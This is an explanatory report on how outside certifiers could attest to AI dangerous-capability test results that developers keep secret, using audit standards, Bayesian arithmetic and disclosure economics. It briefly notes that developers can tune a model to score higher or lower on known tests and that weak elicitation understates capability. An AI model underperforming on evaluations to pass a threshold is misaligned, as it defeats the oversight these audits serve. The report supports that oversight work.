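# Third-party attestation of AI evaluation results that are not published

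## What it means to certify a test result that stays secret

In third-party attestation, an outside party examines the evidence for a claim, usually in private, and then signs a public statement of its conclusion. Shareholders rely on it when they read a company's audited accounts, because the auditor has seen ledgers that they haven't. Similarly, accountants write SOC 2 reports on how well a firm protects its customers' data, and the International Atomic Energy Agency draws public conclusions about nuclear material from confidential inspections.

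In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed a version of such certification for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They argue that many details relevant to the safety of those systems are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, so publishing more cannot by itself settle whether a company's claims are true. For example, an AI company (the developer) may report that its model did poorly on a test of dangerous knowledge while withholding the questions, the answers and sometimes the score. A certifier, which may be an audit firm, a testing organisation or a government body, can examine the undisclosed result and sign an attestation statement about it.

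### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm or cause it unaided. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the usual subjects: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge; manipulation; deception; AI research; and unconstrained autonomy. In practice, developers concentrate on weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

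The simplest form of AI evaluation is a benchmark. A tester gives the model a fixed set of tasks, records and scores its answers, and compares the total with human experts' performance or a threshold chosen beforehand. The score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort the tester makes to get the model to show its full ability, for example by giving it tools or several attempts. If the tester does this carelessly, the score may understate what the model can do.

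The score matters because developers have tied decisions to it. Under most companies' safety frameworks, a model that crosses a capability threshold triggers extra safeguards, and the developer must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A result just under the threshold therefore saves the developer work and perhaps a delay. Some companies use numerical thresholds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), xAI sets thresholds by scores on public benchmarks, and Magic, a smaller developer, uses quantitative thresholds of its own. Others rely on judgement across many tests. Anthropic judged in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but fell short of the next threshold, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to make new ones. The company held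 that view "with some uncertainty".

### Why developers withhold results

The most obvious reason to keep a test result secret is that the material behind it is hazardous. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may have questions and an answer key that contain part of what a weapon-maker would want to know. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing the research question, the general method, the high-level findings, the study's limitations and an example question with anything dangerous removed. It recommends sharing detailed methods and fully specified threat models (accounts of who might do what, and how) only with trusted networks of experts and agencies, and sharing specific vulnerabilities and private datasets with almost nobody.

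Publishing a test's questions can also spoil the test. Questions posted online can end up in the training data of later models, and a high score may then reflect memory more than ability. A developer that knows the questions can also prepare its model to score higher or lower on them, whichever suits it. Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against this sort of gaming. These are reasons to keep the questions and the answer key secret, but not the score.

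Companies also keep information secret for commercial reasons, including benchmarks they paid to build, the techniques they use to draw out a model's abilities, and the infrastructure on which they run the tests. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted elicitation techniques made public, but they did not reach a consensus. The Forum therefore placed the techniques in the trusted tier and suggested that developers might publish less detailed information, such as the number of hours spent on elicitation.

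Government classification is the least publicly documented reason for keeping a test result secret. The Frontier Model Forum mentions in passing that outside assessors may be especially helpful in "highly specialized or classified areas", where developers may lack the data or the expertise. A test built on classified data is subject to the same restrictions as the data, so the developer cannot release the details even if it wants to, and the certifier will have to be a government body or employ people with clearances.

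How much to withhold may also depend on the test result. The Forum's brief reports that some experts think developers should disclose more when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. The details are less hazardous if the claim is true, and outsiders have more need to check the claim. When a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may choose to publish little beyond an overall risk level. If developers followed this advice consistently, a thin report would itself be a sign of a bad result. Hazard also justifies secrecy least when a developer claims that its model is not yet dangerous, which is the claim it most wants the public to accept.

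### The developer, the certifier and the reader

Accounting standards define the roles in some detail. *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2014), issued by New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB), is that country's version of ISAE 3000, the international standard for attestation on subjects other than past financial statements. Every such engagement has at least three parties: one responsible for the thing under examination, a practitioner who examines it, and the intended users of the practitioner's report. For an AI test, these are the developer, the certifier and the reader. The developer must have a reasonable basis for its own figures, even when the certifier has signed off on them.

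The reader is the hardest of the three to identify. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, notes that a report posted on a website will reach people nobody identified at the start, who may not understand its purpose. It advises practitioners to accept such work only if they can at least describe a typical user, because otherwise they may be unable to tell whether the criteria are suitable. For example, a regulator deciding whether to intervene and a hospital deciding whether to buy will want different information from the same statement about a biology test.

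The international vocabulary for product testing, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, defines attestation as issuing a statement that something has met specified requirements. It has separate terms for a company's statement about itself and an outsider's statement, so third-party attestation is distinct from a developer's own report. AI developers publish many reports of their own. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared those on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that each included some useful details the others left out. Outsiders can criticise such reports, as MCNAIR did with Anthropic's biological judgement on Mythos 5.1, but they work from the evidence the developer chose to publish.

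Attestation also differs from a test that the outsider runs itself. ISAE 3000 calls the latter a direct engagement, in which the practitioner does the measuring. In an attestation engagement, someone else measures and the practitioner concludes on whether the reported outcome is right. Anthropic wrote that outside testing by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, was consistent with Anthropic's own conclusion about Claude Mythos 5's ability to automate AI research. That testing was a separate measurement, so METR could agree with the conclusion without having checked any of Anthropic's figures. Conversely, a certifier can confirm every figure from a badly designed test, and this failure is probably more common.

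A privately delivered opinion differs from an attestation in who receives it. Under ISAE 3000, consulting work is generally for the client's use and benefit alone. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists four options for what an evaluator can publish after a review inside a developer's offices: nothing, only the fact that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. Announcing that a review happened takes little effort, and readers can easily mistake it for approval. An attestation has to contain a conclusion that somebody could later show to be wrong.

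Most outside work on AI models so far has been direct testing. Charnock and colleagues describe evaluators who typically accessed models through the same kind of remote connection as customers and saw little of the developer's internal systems. Recent rules do not require signed statements about individual results either. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has signatories ensure that qualified outsiders conduct evaluations, and an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law.

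### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

In a report on how its members use outside assessors, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) divides the assessors' work by purpose into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking what the developer did. An assessor may repeat the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring method, usually concentrating on results that are surprising or close to a threshold. It may review the methodology, asking whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or just a good grasp of microbiology. Or it may read the whole argument from test results to safety conclusion and look for weak inferences, such as concluding that a capability is absent because the tests didn't find it. These checks catch different errors. Repeating a test can expose a scoring bug that a methodology review would miss, but it won't reveal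 that the test measures the wrong thing.

Robustness means examining the same safety question with other methods the assessor chooses, including deliberate attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff it lacks, for example to design a test in a specialised field.

Attestation is publicly signed confirmation. Robustness work can strengthen it, and the Forum suggests adding such work as a model nears a threshold. Supplementation can conflict with attestation, because an outsider who helped design a test and later certified the result would be assessing its own work. ICAEW warns accountants about the same problem when they advise a client before examining it. The Forum's report describes what its member companies do or have considered doing, and it leaves the timing and depth of each assessment largely to them. It does not require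 publication for confirmation, robustness work or supplementation.

### Two hundred biology tasks

In an invented case that illustrates the remaining terms, a developer writes 200 biology tasks and withholds them. It runs them on its new model, counts 76 as solved, and announces that the model scored 38%, below the 50% at which the developer's policy treats a model as dangerous. The developer then invites a certifier to look at the records and publish a statement.

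The *claim* is the statement the certifier will vouch for. "The model solved 76 of our 200 tasks" reports a count. "The model is below our danger threshold" also relies on a rule for interpreting that count. "The model cannot help anyone make a weapon" is a much broader claim that the test could not establish on its own. ISAE 3000 distinguishes the thing measured, here the model's ability in biology, from the reported measurement, here the score of 38%. Certifying the score does not certify a reader's broader conclusions about the model's ability.

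The result is measured against the *criteria*, which are the 50% line and the rules on what counts as solved, how many attempts the model gets and which tools it may use. The standard requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to readers. The developer can publish its rules without its tasks, but a detailed marking scheme for a hazardous task may contain the hazardous answer. If some of the criteria also stay secret, the public has to trust the certifier's judgment of the criteria as well as its judgment of the result.

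*Evidence* is what the certifier uses to reach its conclusion, such as the tasks, the transcripts of the model's answers, the marks, and the logs that identify the model version. The standard distinguishes the quantity of evidence from its quality. For example, two hundred complete transcripts are worthless if they come from the wrong model.

*Materiality* is the size of error or omission that would change a reader's decision. The threshold corresponds to 100 tasks, so the developer has a margin of 24. If the certifier finds three wrongly marked answers, the score rises to 39.5% and nobody's decision changes. Under the standard, though, practitioners should consider small errors together. Ten answers marked too harshly, eight cut off by a software fault and six lost to a broken tool would bring the total to exactly 100 and make the claim false.

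The margin is smaller for a reader who cares about the model's general ability, not just these particular tasks. If the 200 tasks are a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of the score is √(0.38 × 0.62 / 200), or about 3.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 31% to 45%. If the model had solved eleven more tasks, the top of that range would have passed 50%. The 38% could also be accurate but misleading if the developer left out an earlier run of the same test that scored 54%.

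The *conclusion* is the certifier's answer. After fuller checking, the certifier states it positively ("in our opinion the claim is fairly stated"), which accountants call reasonable assurance. After lighter checking, the certifier says only that "nothing came to our attention" to suggest otherwise, which accountants call limited assurance. If the certifier found a material error or could not get evidence it needed, it should qualify the conclusion, reverse it or decline to give one.

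Even a clean conclusion leaves a reader with questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has 28 criteria covering, among other things, how testers built and scored a test and how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities. Because the 200 tasks are secret, the certifier has to check much of this on the public's behalf.

The developer may have tested the wrong model, such as an earlier version than the one it released or a version trained to refuse dangerous requests. Suppose the model refused 40 of the 200 tasks and the developer marked them all as failures. If the model could have solved 24 of those, its underlying ability is at the threshold.

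The test may not have been hard enough. The Singapore document warns that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. The 38% measures what this model did with these prompts and tools, and a more patient attacker might get more out of it.

A certifier can be most confident about whether the developer scored the answers correctly, because it can mark the transcripts again without seeing the developer's marks and count the disagreements.

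A certifier can confirm that a result of 38% is below a 50% threshold without anyone knowing whether 50% is the right threshold, so it would do well to state who set it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes common danger thresholds for the industry, found less data for biological risk than for cyber risk. It identified expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of an attack as a key missing input.

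The public cannot repeat the test, so people have to judge the certifier by whether its staff understand both biology and AI models, who chose and paid it, and what it stands to lose if the result it certified turns out to be wrong.

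## How far a certificate should change a reader's mind

A reader who sees only the certifier's signed conclusion has to weigh it against what they already thought of the developer's claim. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, uses it in the form of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(clean statement | claim true) / P(clean statement | claim false)

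The prior odds are the reader's odds that the claim is true before seeing the statement, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is the probability that the certifier would sign a clean statement if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would sign one if the claim were false.

Suppose a reader thinks it 70% likely, or odds of 7 to 3, that the model tested on the 200 secret biology tasks is below the danger threshold. Suppose also that the certifier signs off on 90% of true claims of this kind and 30% of false ones. A certificate then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds to 7 to 1 and the reader's belief to 87.5%. If better checking cuts the share of false claims certified to 10%, the ratio is 9, the odds rise to 21 to 1, and the reader's belief rises to about 95%.

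| Belief before the statement | Belief after, if 30% of false claims pass | Belief after, if 10% of false claims pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56% | 79% |
| 70% | 87.5% | 95% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

Almost all of the possible gain for readers comes from lowering the second probability, the chance that a false claim is certified. A certifier that never turned away a true claim would raise the first probability from 0.9 to 1. That would matter a good deal to honest developers, but it would only move a reader who started at 70% to 88.6% instead of 87.5%.

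Milgrom calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth. A clean statement from a certifier that signs everything is neutral, so it should not change any reader's mind. He also proves that the signal with the higher likelihood ratio is more favourable whatever the reader believed beforehand. Readers who disagree about a model can therefore still agree about which of two certificates is stronger.

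### How false claims get a clean statement

Attestations of AI results are too new for anyone to have counted how often they are wrong, so a reader has to estimate the chance that a false claim gets a clean statement by considering how that could happen. Imagine 100 false claims that a model is below its threshold, of which 30 get a clean statement. Perhaps 12 pass because the test was weak, even though the certifier correctly confirmed the score. Another 8 pass because the certifier missed an error, such as wrongly marked answers. Another 6 pass because the scope was too narrow, so the certifier examined the run that scored 38% but not the earlier one that scored 54%. In the last 4, the certifier saw the problem but signed anyway, under pressure from a developer whose business or cooperation it wanted to keep.

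The split is invented, but it shows why checking the same records more carefully soon stops helping. If the certifier marked every transcript again and caught all 8 errors, the rate would fall from 30% to 22%, and the reader's belief would rise from 87.5% to 90.5%. Getting the rate down to 10% would also require a better test.

Adding a second certifier has the same problem. Two independent clean statements would together multiply the odds by 9 and raise the reader's confidence to 95%. But if both certifiers rely on the developer's test, the 12 claims that passed because the test was weak will pass both times. Even if the certifiers' other mistakes are unrelated, the reader's confidence should rise only to about 92%.

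How far a certificate should change a reader's mind also depends on which claim the reader uses it to support. A weak test is no reason to doubt the number of tasks a model solved, but it is a reason to give the certificate less weight as reassurance about biological weapons.

### When silence is bad news

The same rule applies when a developer publishes no certificate, if readers know that the certifier examined the claim and didn't sign a clean statement. The certifier withholds a clean statement from 10% of true claims and 70% of false ones, so a reader who thought the claim was 70% likely to be true should lower that to 25%.

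Under some conditions readers should be harsher still. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) gives the example of a seller with closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can be vague or silent about the number, but cannot lie. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. Every seller whose box isn't empty therefore gains by disclosing the number, so all the information comes out without a law requiring it, a process economists call unravelling.

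Milgrom reaches the same result in a model where a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may hide any of them but not misreport them. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman hides is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

Both results assume that the seller knows the product's quality and that disclosure costs nothing. Grossman also assumes that buyers can check a statement for free after the sale, for example by opening the box. The public can never check the results of a secret biology test. A certifier can partly make up for this by checking on the public's behalf, though with the error rates above, and several other assumptions still fail.

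Even when the certifier keeps the tasks secret, an assessment takes up staff time, may delay a release, and exposes trade secrets to outsiders. Grossman notes that his theorem does not hold when disclosure is costly. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) credits Robert Verrecchia with showing in 1983 that sellers of relatively low quality stay silent in that case. A developer with a moderately good result may decide that a certificate isn't worth the trouble, so the lack of one doesn't imply the worst possible result.

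Milgrom assumes that the buyer can also verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he calls this assumption extreme. Readers of an AI company's report usually can't tell how many tests the company ran. Grossman concedes in a footnote that disclosure laws seem useful when a buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask", and few readers would think to ask about an abandoned run that scored 54%. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports as many of the most favourable items as the buyer can absorb, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item reported. Readers have reason to be just as cautious about a short public summary of a long series of tests.

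The most damaging failure is that readers may not know whether an assessment took place. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied managers' reluctance to publish what they know about their firms. Asseyer and Weksler summarise the result as showing that if some sellers have no information, those with bad information can stay silent and appear uninformed.

In Grossman's apple example, how much silence should lower a buyer's estimate depends on how many sellers have counted their apples. Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and a quarter of sellers have never counted theirs. Sellers who have counted will then stay silent if they have fewer than about 33. Half of the silent sellers' boxes are uncounted and hold 50 apples on average, and the other half are counted and hold about 17 on average. Buyers will therefore pay for about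 33 apples, so a seller who has counted only 20 does better by saying nothing. If only 4% of sellers hadn't counted, the cutoff would fall to about 17. It reaches zero only when buyers are sure that every seller has counted.

### Why a monopoly certifier may reveal very little

So far we have assumed that the certifier reports whatever it finds, but a certifier that sells its services can also choose how much to report. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, showed that in some markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

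Suppose buyers in the apple market pay a dollar for each apple they expect in a box. The certifier offers every seller a seal for just under $50, whatever is in the box. Buyers treat a box without a seal as empty. Sealed boxes hold 50 apples on average, so they sell for $50 each, and every seller buys the seal. The certifier collects nearly the whole value of the market, but buyers learn nothing from the seal, which has a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' rule. If the certifier published exact counts for a flat fee instead, sellers with few apples would refuse to pay. Its most profitable fee would be $25, only boxes with more than 50 apples would get a certificate, and it would earn an average of $12.50 a box, including boxes without certificates.

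This result also depends on its assumptions, one of which is that the seller knows the product's quality from the start. In *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, Pollrich and Strausz (2023) study a general version of such models. Buyers can see whether a seller sought certification, and the certifier profits by making uncertified goods look as bad as possible. They find that a certifier whose fee varies with the outcome can earn the same profit while disclosing everything, so the vagueness comes partly from the flat fee. In a working paper, Quesada and Peyrache found no disclosure when buyers were indifferent to risk, but full disclosure above a threshold when buyers were averse to it. Lizzeri also showed that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

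Lizzeri's model fits AI certification best in having few able certifiers. Its assumption that buyers think the worst of uncertified products fits badly. Customers use uncertified AI models every day without thinking the worst of them, so a certifier cannot charge developers to avoid that assumption. Lizzeri also assumes that sellers know the quality of their products, but developers may not know how capable their own models are. Lizzeri's result is therefore more useful as a warning about meaningless seals than as a forecast of what AI certifiers will do.

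Asseyer and Weksler change two of these assumptions in ways that bring the model closer to AI. Their seller doesn't know the quality before paying for certification, and their buyers can't see whether the seller paid. If certification costs the certifier something and higher-quality goods are also worth more to their seller, a profit-seeking certifier sets a fee at which only some sellers buy. Buyers then can't tell sellers who withhold bad results from those who never applied, so the certifier's pricing creates Dye's problem. A regulator could get more information to buyers by requiring a *less* precise certificate, because more sellers would buy and disclose it. Asseyer and Weksler point out that only about half of US municipal bonds carry a credit rating, on a scale of about 20 steps, while the much coarser Energy Star label covers 96% of the American dishwasher market. The two markets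 differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence.

A certifier that reports only pass or fail may be trying to inform the public rather than serve the developer. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) consider a certifier that wants only to inform the public and cannot force anyone to apply. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and applying costs a firm the equivalent of 40 points. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only firms above 80 apply. If it instead publishes a pass for every applicant above 50, the whole top half applies, and the public's average squared error in judging quality is about half as large. Among the environmental labels they examined, only 5 of 174 voluntary ones gave fine or exact grades, whereas all 5 mandatory ones did. If the law requires a developer to undergo an assessment, this reason for reporting only pass or fail no longer applies.

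### What a silent exit changes

Some assessments, including a pilot by METR, have allowed a silent exit, which lets a developer withdraw before publication without anyone disclosing it. If developers do this only when the findings are bad, the certifier still publishes the same clean statements, so the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 don't change. A reader who sees a clean statement should still raise their confidence from 70% to 87.5%.

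Readers can currently infer very little from the absence of a certificate. If one developer in five commissions an assessment, regardless of whether its claim is true, readers will see no certificate for 82% of true claims (80% that nobody assessed, plus 2% where the certifier would not sign) and for 94% of false ones. Seeing no certificate should then lower a reader's belief in the claim from 70% to 67%, whereas knowing that the developer had failed to get a clean statement would lower it to 25%. If nine developers in ten commissioned assessments, seeing no certificate would lower it to 38%. A right to withdraw without disclosing the assessment therefore protects developers most while assessments are rare, as they are now.

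Announcing each assessment when it begins would make it much harder for a developer to withhold a bad result and let readers assume that no assessment took place. In a later model, Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found that the more likely investors are to learn whether a firm has received information, the worse the news has to be before the firm withholds it.

A clean statement keeps its value only if the developer gets one attempt. If the developer can drop a certifier without disclosing it and try another, a false claim has several chances to pass. With three certifiers that make independent mistakes, about 66% of false claims would eventually get a clean statement, along with nearly all true ones. A reader who was 70% confident in the claim should then rise only to 78%, but one who doesn't know about the earlier attempts will rise to 87.5%.

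*Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) describes this pattern in other markets. Academic journals rarely reveal which papers they rejected, and authors start with the best journal and work their way down. Credit rating agencies came closer to letting clients withdraw unnoticed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission observed in 2008 that an issuer unhappy with a proposed rating could pay a "break-up fee" and the agency might never publish the rating. The commission proposed making agencies publish all their ratings.

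Hidden rejections also hurt sellers that were never rejected. In Farhi and colleagues' model, a seller can apply first to a demanding certifier and, if it fails, go to an easier one. Suppose half of products are of high quality and half of sellers try the demanding certifier first. If no rejections leak, buyers can give a product with the easier certificate only a one in three chance of being high quality, even if its seller went straight to the easier certifier. If every rejection leaked, buyers could identify the sellers that had gone straight to the easier certifier and would give their products a one in two chance.

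The model assumes that certifiers stick to their announced disclosure policy, because of reputation or credible internal checks. When a developer can exit silently, the certifier has a reason to break that policy, because reporting a serious problem may lose it the publication, future access and, where the developer is paying, future fees. Farhi and colleagues write that certifiers chosen by sellers "must first cater to the sellers' desires". The certifier may soften a finding just enough to keep the developer from leaving. If that raised the share of false claims that pass from 30% to 45%, a clean statement would justify only 82% confidence in the claim, but readers could not see the change and would remain 87.5% confident.

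## Assurance levels: how much checking stands behind a conclusion

A certifier that examines more of the evidence is less likely to sign off on a false claim, but the work costs more and takes longer. Accountants therefore offer different amounts of checking, called assurance levels. The conclusion is worded differently at each level, so readers can tell roughly how much work the certifier did. The international rules are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), and the New Zealand standard is based on them. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) also based its attestation standards on ISAE 3000, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA Completes Clarity Project for Attestation Standards*.

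### Reasonable assurance, limited assurance and agreed-upon procedures

For reasonable assurance, a certifier has to bring the risk of approving a materially wrong claim down to "an acceptably low level". It works out how the claim could be wrong, designs checks for those risks, and studies the developer's own safeguards against error (internal controls). For the 200 biology tasks, these controls might be a second marker who rescores some answers and a log of which model version ran. Asking staff whether the controls exist is not enough. A certifier that wants to rely on the second marker and do less checking itself must also test whether the marker catches mistakes. Reasonable assurance still falls short of certainty, partly because certifiers work from samples and partly because much of their evidence is persuasive but not conclusive.

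For limited assurance, the certifier accepts a higher risk and concentrates on the places where a material error is likely. It may examine fewer items, rely more on questions to staff, and use analytical procedures, which check whether figures fit the expected pattern. For example, if the developer's previous model scored 45% and the new one 38%, the certifier would ask why the score fell. If the answer suggests that the score may be materially wrong, the certifier has to keep checking until it can determine whether it is.

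The IAASB requires limited assurance to raise readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". Anything between that minimum and reasonable assurance qualifies, so two statements with the same conclusion can rest on very different amounts of work. For this reason, the certifier must summarise what it did and warn readers that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given. If a developer expects a bad finding and asks for a lighter engagement, the certifier may not agree without a reasonable justification, and it may not disregard the evidence it already has.

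The American standards call an engagement that gives reasonable assurance an examination, and one that gives limited assurance a review. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* explains that section AT-C 105 applies to every engagement, and a further section applies to each type of service. Section 205 covers examinations and section 210 covers reviews. In an examination, the certifier gives an opinion on whether the subject meets the criteria, or whether the developer's assertion is fairly stated, in all material respects, according to the practitioners' guide *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*. In a review, the certifier reports only whether it "is aware of any material modifications that should be made", as Deloitte's *AICPA Issues Revised Statement on Review Engagements* (2020) quotes the standard. The same revision let reviewers give an adverse conclusion (AICPA,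 2020), so a review can state plainly that the claim is wrong.

A reviewer still can't rely on inquiry alone. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* describes changes that the AICPA put out for comment in 2026, which would take effect in June 2029. The changes reaffirm this rule and the need for other checks where the subject isn't numerical, as with a transcript of a model's answer. However, a reviewer would not have to obtain evidence that the information it receives is accurate and complete. In the biology case, it could work from the 200 transcripts the developer supplied without establishing whether the developer had run the test before. The abandoned run that scored 54% is therefore easier to miss in a review than in an examination.

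Section 215 covers agreed-upon procedures, in which the certifier carries out specified checks and reports what it found. The certifier gives no opinion or conclusion, and its findings must be facts that someone else could verify, as the Journal of Accountancy explained when the AICPA revised the section. Under PCAOB's *AT Section 201*, an older standard kept by the US audit regulator, the named users of the report are responsible for whether the checks are sufficient. That arrangement suits a regulator who knows what to ask for much better than it suits the public, because people who have never seen the test can't judge which checks it needs.

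The three statements about the biology test might read as follows:

- **Reasonable assurance:** "In our opinion, the reported score of 76 out of 200 is fairly stated, in all material respects, under the published scoring rules."
- **Limited assurance:** "Based on the work described, nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe that the score is materially misstated."
- **Agreed-upon procedures:** "We marked 14 of the failed answers again. Our marks matched the developer's in all 14."

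A certifier may also combine levels. It could give reasonable assurance that the developer counted correctly and limited assurance that no earlier run exists, as long as it states a separate conclusion on each.

### The audit risk model

Auditors often plan their work with a simple formula:

AR = IR × CR × DR

Audit risk (AR) is the chance that the claim is materially wrong and the certifier approves it anyway. Inherent risk (IR) is the chance that the claim would be materially wrong if the developer had no internal controls. Control risk (CR) is the chance that the controls fail to prevent or correct such an error. Detection risk (DR) is the chance that the certifier's checks miss an error that remains. The PCAOB's *AS 1101*, the American standard on audit risk, attributes inherent and control risk to the company. An auditor, or here a certifier, can assess those two risks but can directly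 change only detection risk.

Suppose the certifier of the biology test wants an audit risk of 5%. Marking long answers about biology is difficult, so it sets inherent risk at the maximum of 1. It estimates that the developer's second marker would catch a material error half the time, which makes control risk 0.5. Detection risk (DR) can then be at most 10%, since 0.05 = 1 × 0.5 × DR. If the developer had no second marker, control risk would be 1 and the certifier would have to reduce detection risk to 5%.

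When the audit risk is 5%, the chance that a clean statement is wrong can be higher than 5%. In 100 engagements like this one, 50 claims would still be materially wrong when they reached the certifier, and the certifier would miss 5 of them. If it also approved all 50 correct claims, 5 of its 55 clean statements would be false, or about 9%. The detection risk is the right input for Bayes' rule because it is the chance that a false claim gets through. It covers only errors measured against the criteria, so it leaves out false claims that pass because the test was weak.

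The percentages are also less precise than they look. The IAASB treats assessing these risks as a matter of professional judgment "rather than a matter capable of precise measurement", and it assigns no figure to either level of assurance. The formula is most useful for showing which risk a certifier should work on.

### How many transcripts to check

For scoring errors, at least, a certifier can calculate the detection risk. Suppose it marks a random sample of transcripts again. It wants to rule out, with 95% confidence, that the developer mis-scored 5% or more of the 200 answers, which means 10 or more. If exactly 10 are wrong, the chance that a sample of n transcripts contains none of them is

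C(190, n) / C(200, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The chance is 5.2% for 50 transcripts and 4.9% for 51, so the certifier needs 51 transcripts without an error. If the set of tasks were very large, the chance would be 0.95 to the power n, and the certifier would need 59.

But ten wrong marks would not change anyone's decision, since the claim fails only if at least 24 of the 124 answers marked as failures were really successes. The certifier needs to check only 14 of those 124, because 24 errors among 124 answers are much easier to find than 10 among 200. If it sampled from all 200, it would need to check 23, since some checks would be wasted on answers that the developer had already counted as successes.

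| Accepted detection risk | Sample from all 200 answers, to catch 10 wrong marks | Sample from the 124 failures, to catch 24 wrong marks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23 | 6 |
| 10% | 41 | 11 |
| 5% | 51 | 14 |

All these figures assume that the certifier finds no errors and makes none itself. To allow for one wrong mark and still rule out 24, it would have to check 22 failed answers.

The last column shows that extra assurance about scoring can require little additional work. The certifier lowers its detection risk from 30% to 5% by reading eight more transcripts. With so few tasks, it might as well mark all 124 failures again.

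None of this would reveal that the developer had elicited the model's abilities poorly. Suppose the developer gave the model one attempt at each task and no search tool, but the model would have solved 110 tasks with ten attempts and the tool. Each transcript marked as a failure still records a real failure, so the certifier would agree with the developer's marks whether it read 14 transcripts, 51 or all 200. Its detection risk for this problem is therefore 100% at every sample size.

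The certifier could find it with a different check, by picking failed tasks at random and running them again with better prompts, more attempts and more tools. If these improvements would turn at least 24 of the 124 failures into successes, a random sample of 14 failed tasks would include at least one of those tasks about 95% of the time. One success would not prove the claim false, but it would justify rerunning many more tasks. If all 14 failed again, the certifier would know only that the model probably stays below the threshold with the certifier's own methods, and a more skilled team might still do better.

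### Whether readers notice the difference

The two levels help only readers who understand the wording, and a review's "nothing came to our attention" can sound like a finding that nothing is wrong. The Center for Audit Quality (2022), a body affiliated with the AICPA, told the US audit regulator that investors may be less likely to misunderstand an examination than a review, because an examination gives the same level of assurance as a financial audit.

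The US Government Accountability Office, which sets the standards for government audits, was more sceptical. The AICPA had proposed that reports on sustainability information distinguish examinations from reviews partly through the phrases "at the underlying assertion level for the disclosures" and "at the disclosure level". GAO (2026) doubted that users would find the phrases meaningful or notice the difference, although they should be able to tell the type of engagement from the rest of the report. It also objected to adding extra steps to one kind of review, because readers might then think that kind gave more assurance than other reviews. It advised anyone who finds a review insufficient to commission an examination.

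Both letters give professional opinions. They do not measure how many readers confuse the levels, which would take an experiment that showed different groups the same claim with different conclusions attached. The possible effect of confusion is easier to estimate. Suppose 30% of false claims pass a limited engagement and 10% pass a reasonable one. A reader who was 70% confident in a claim beforehand and mistook a limited engagement for a reasonable one would end up about 95% confident instead of 87.5%, and would underestimate the chance that the claim is false by more than half.

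### The AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues adapted the idea of assurance levels to frontier AI companies, proposing four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor sees more, stays longer and relies less on the company's unverified claims.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What it still can't rule out | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
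|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Several model versions by remote connection, and a little internal information | Deliberate concealment, and abilities that need sophisticated elicitation | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Key systems in more depth, samples of logs, full safety arguments, and staff | Problems in areas it didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
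| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Extremely sophisticated deception | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records and hardware, with short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

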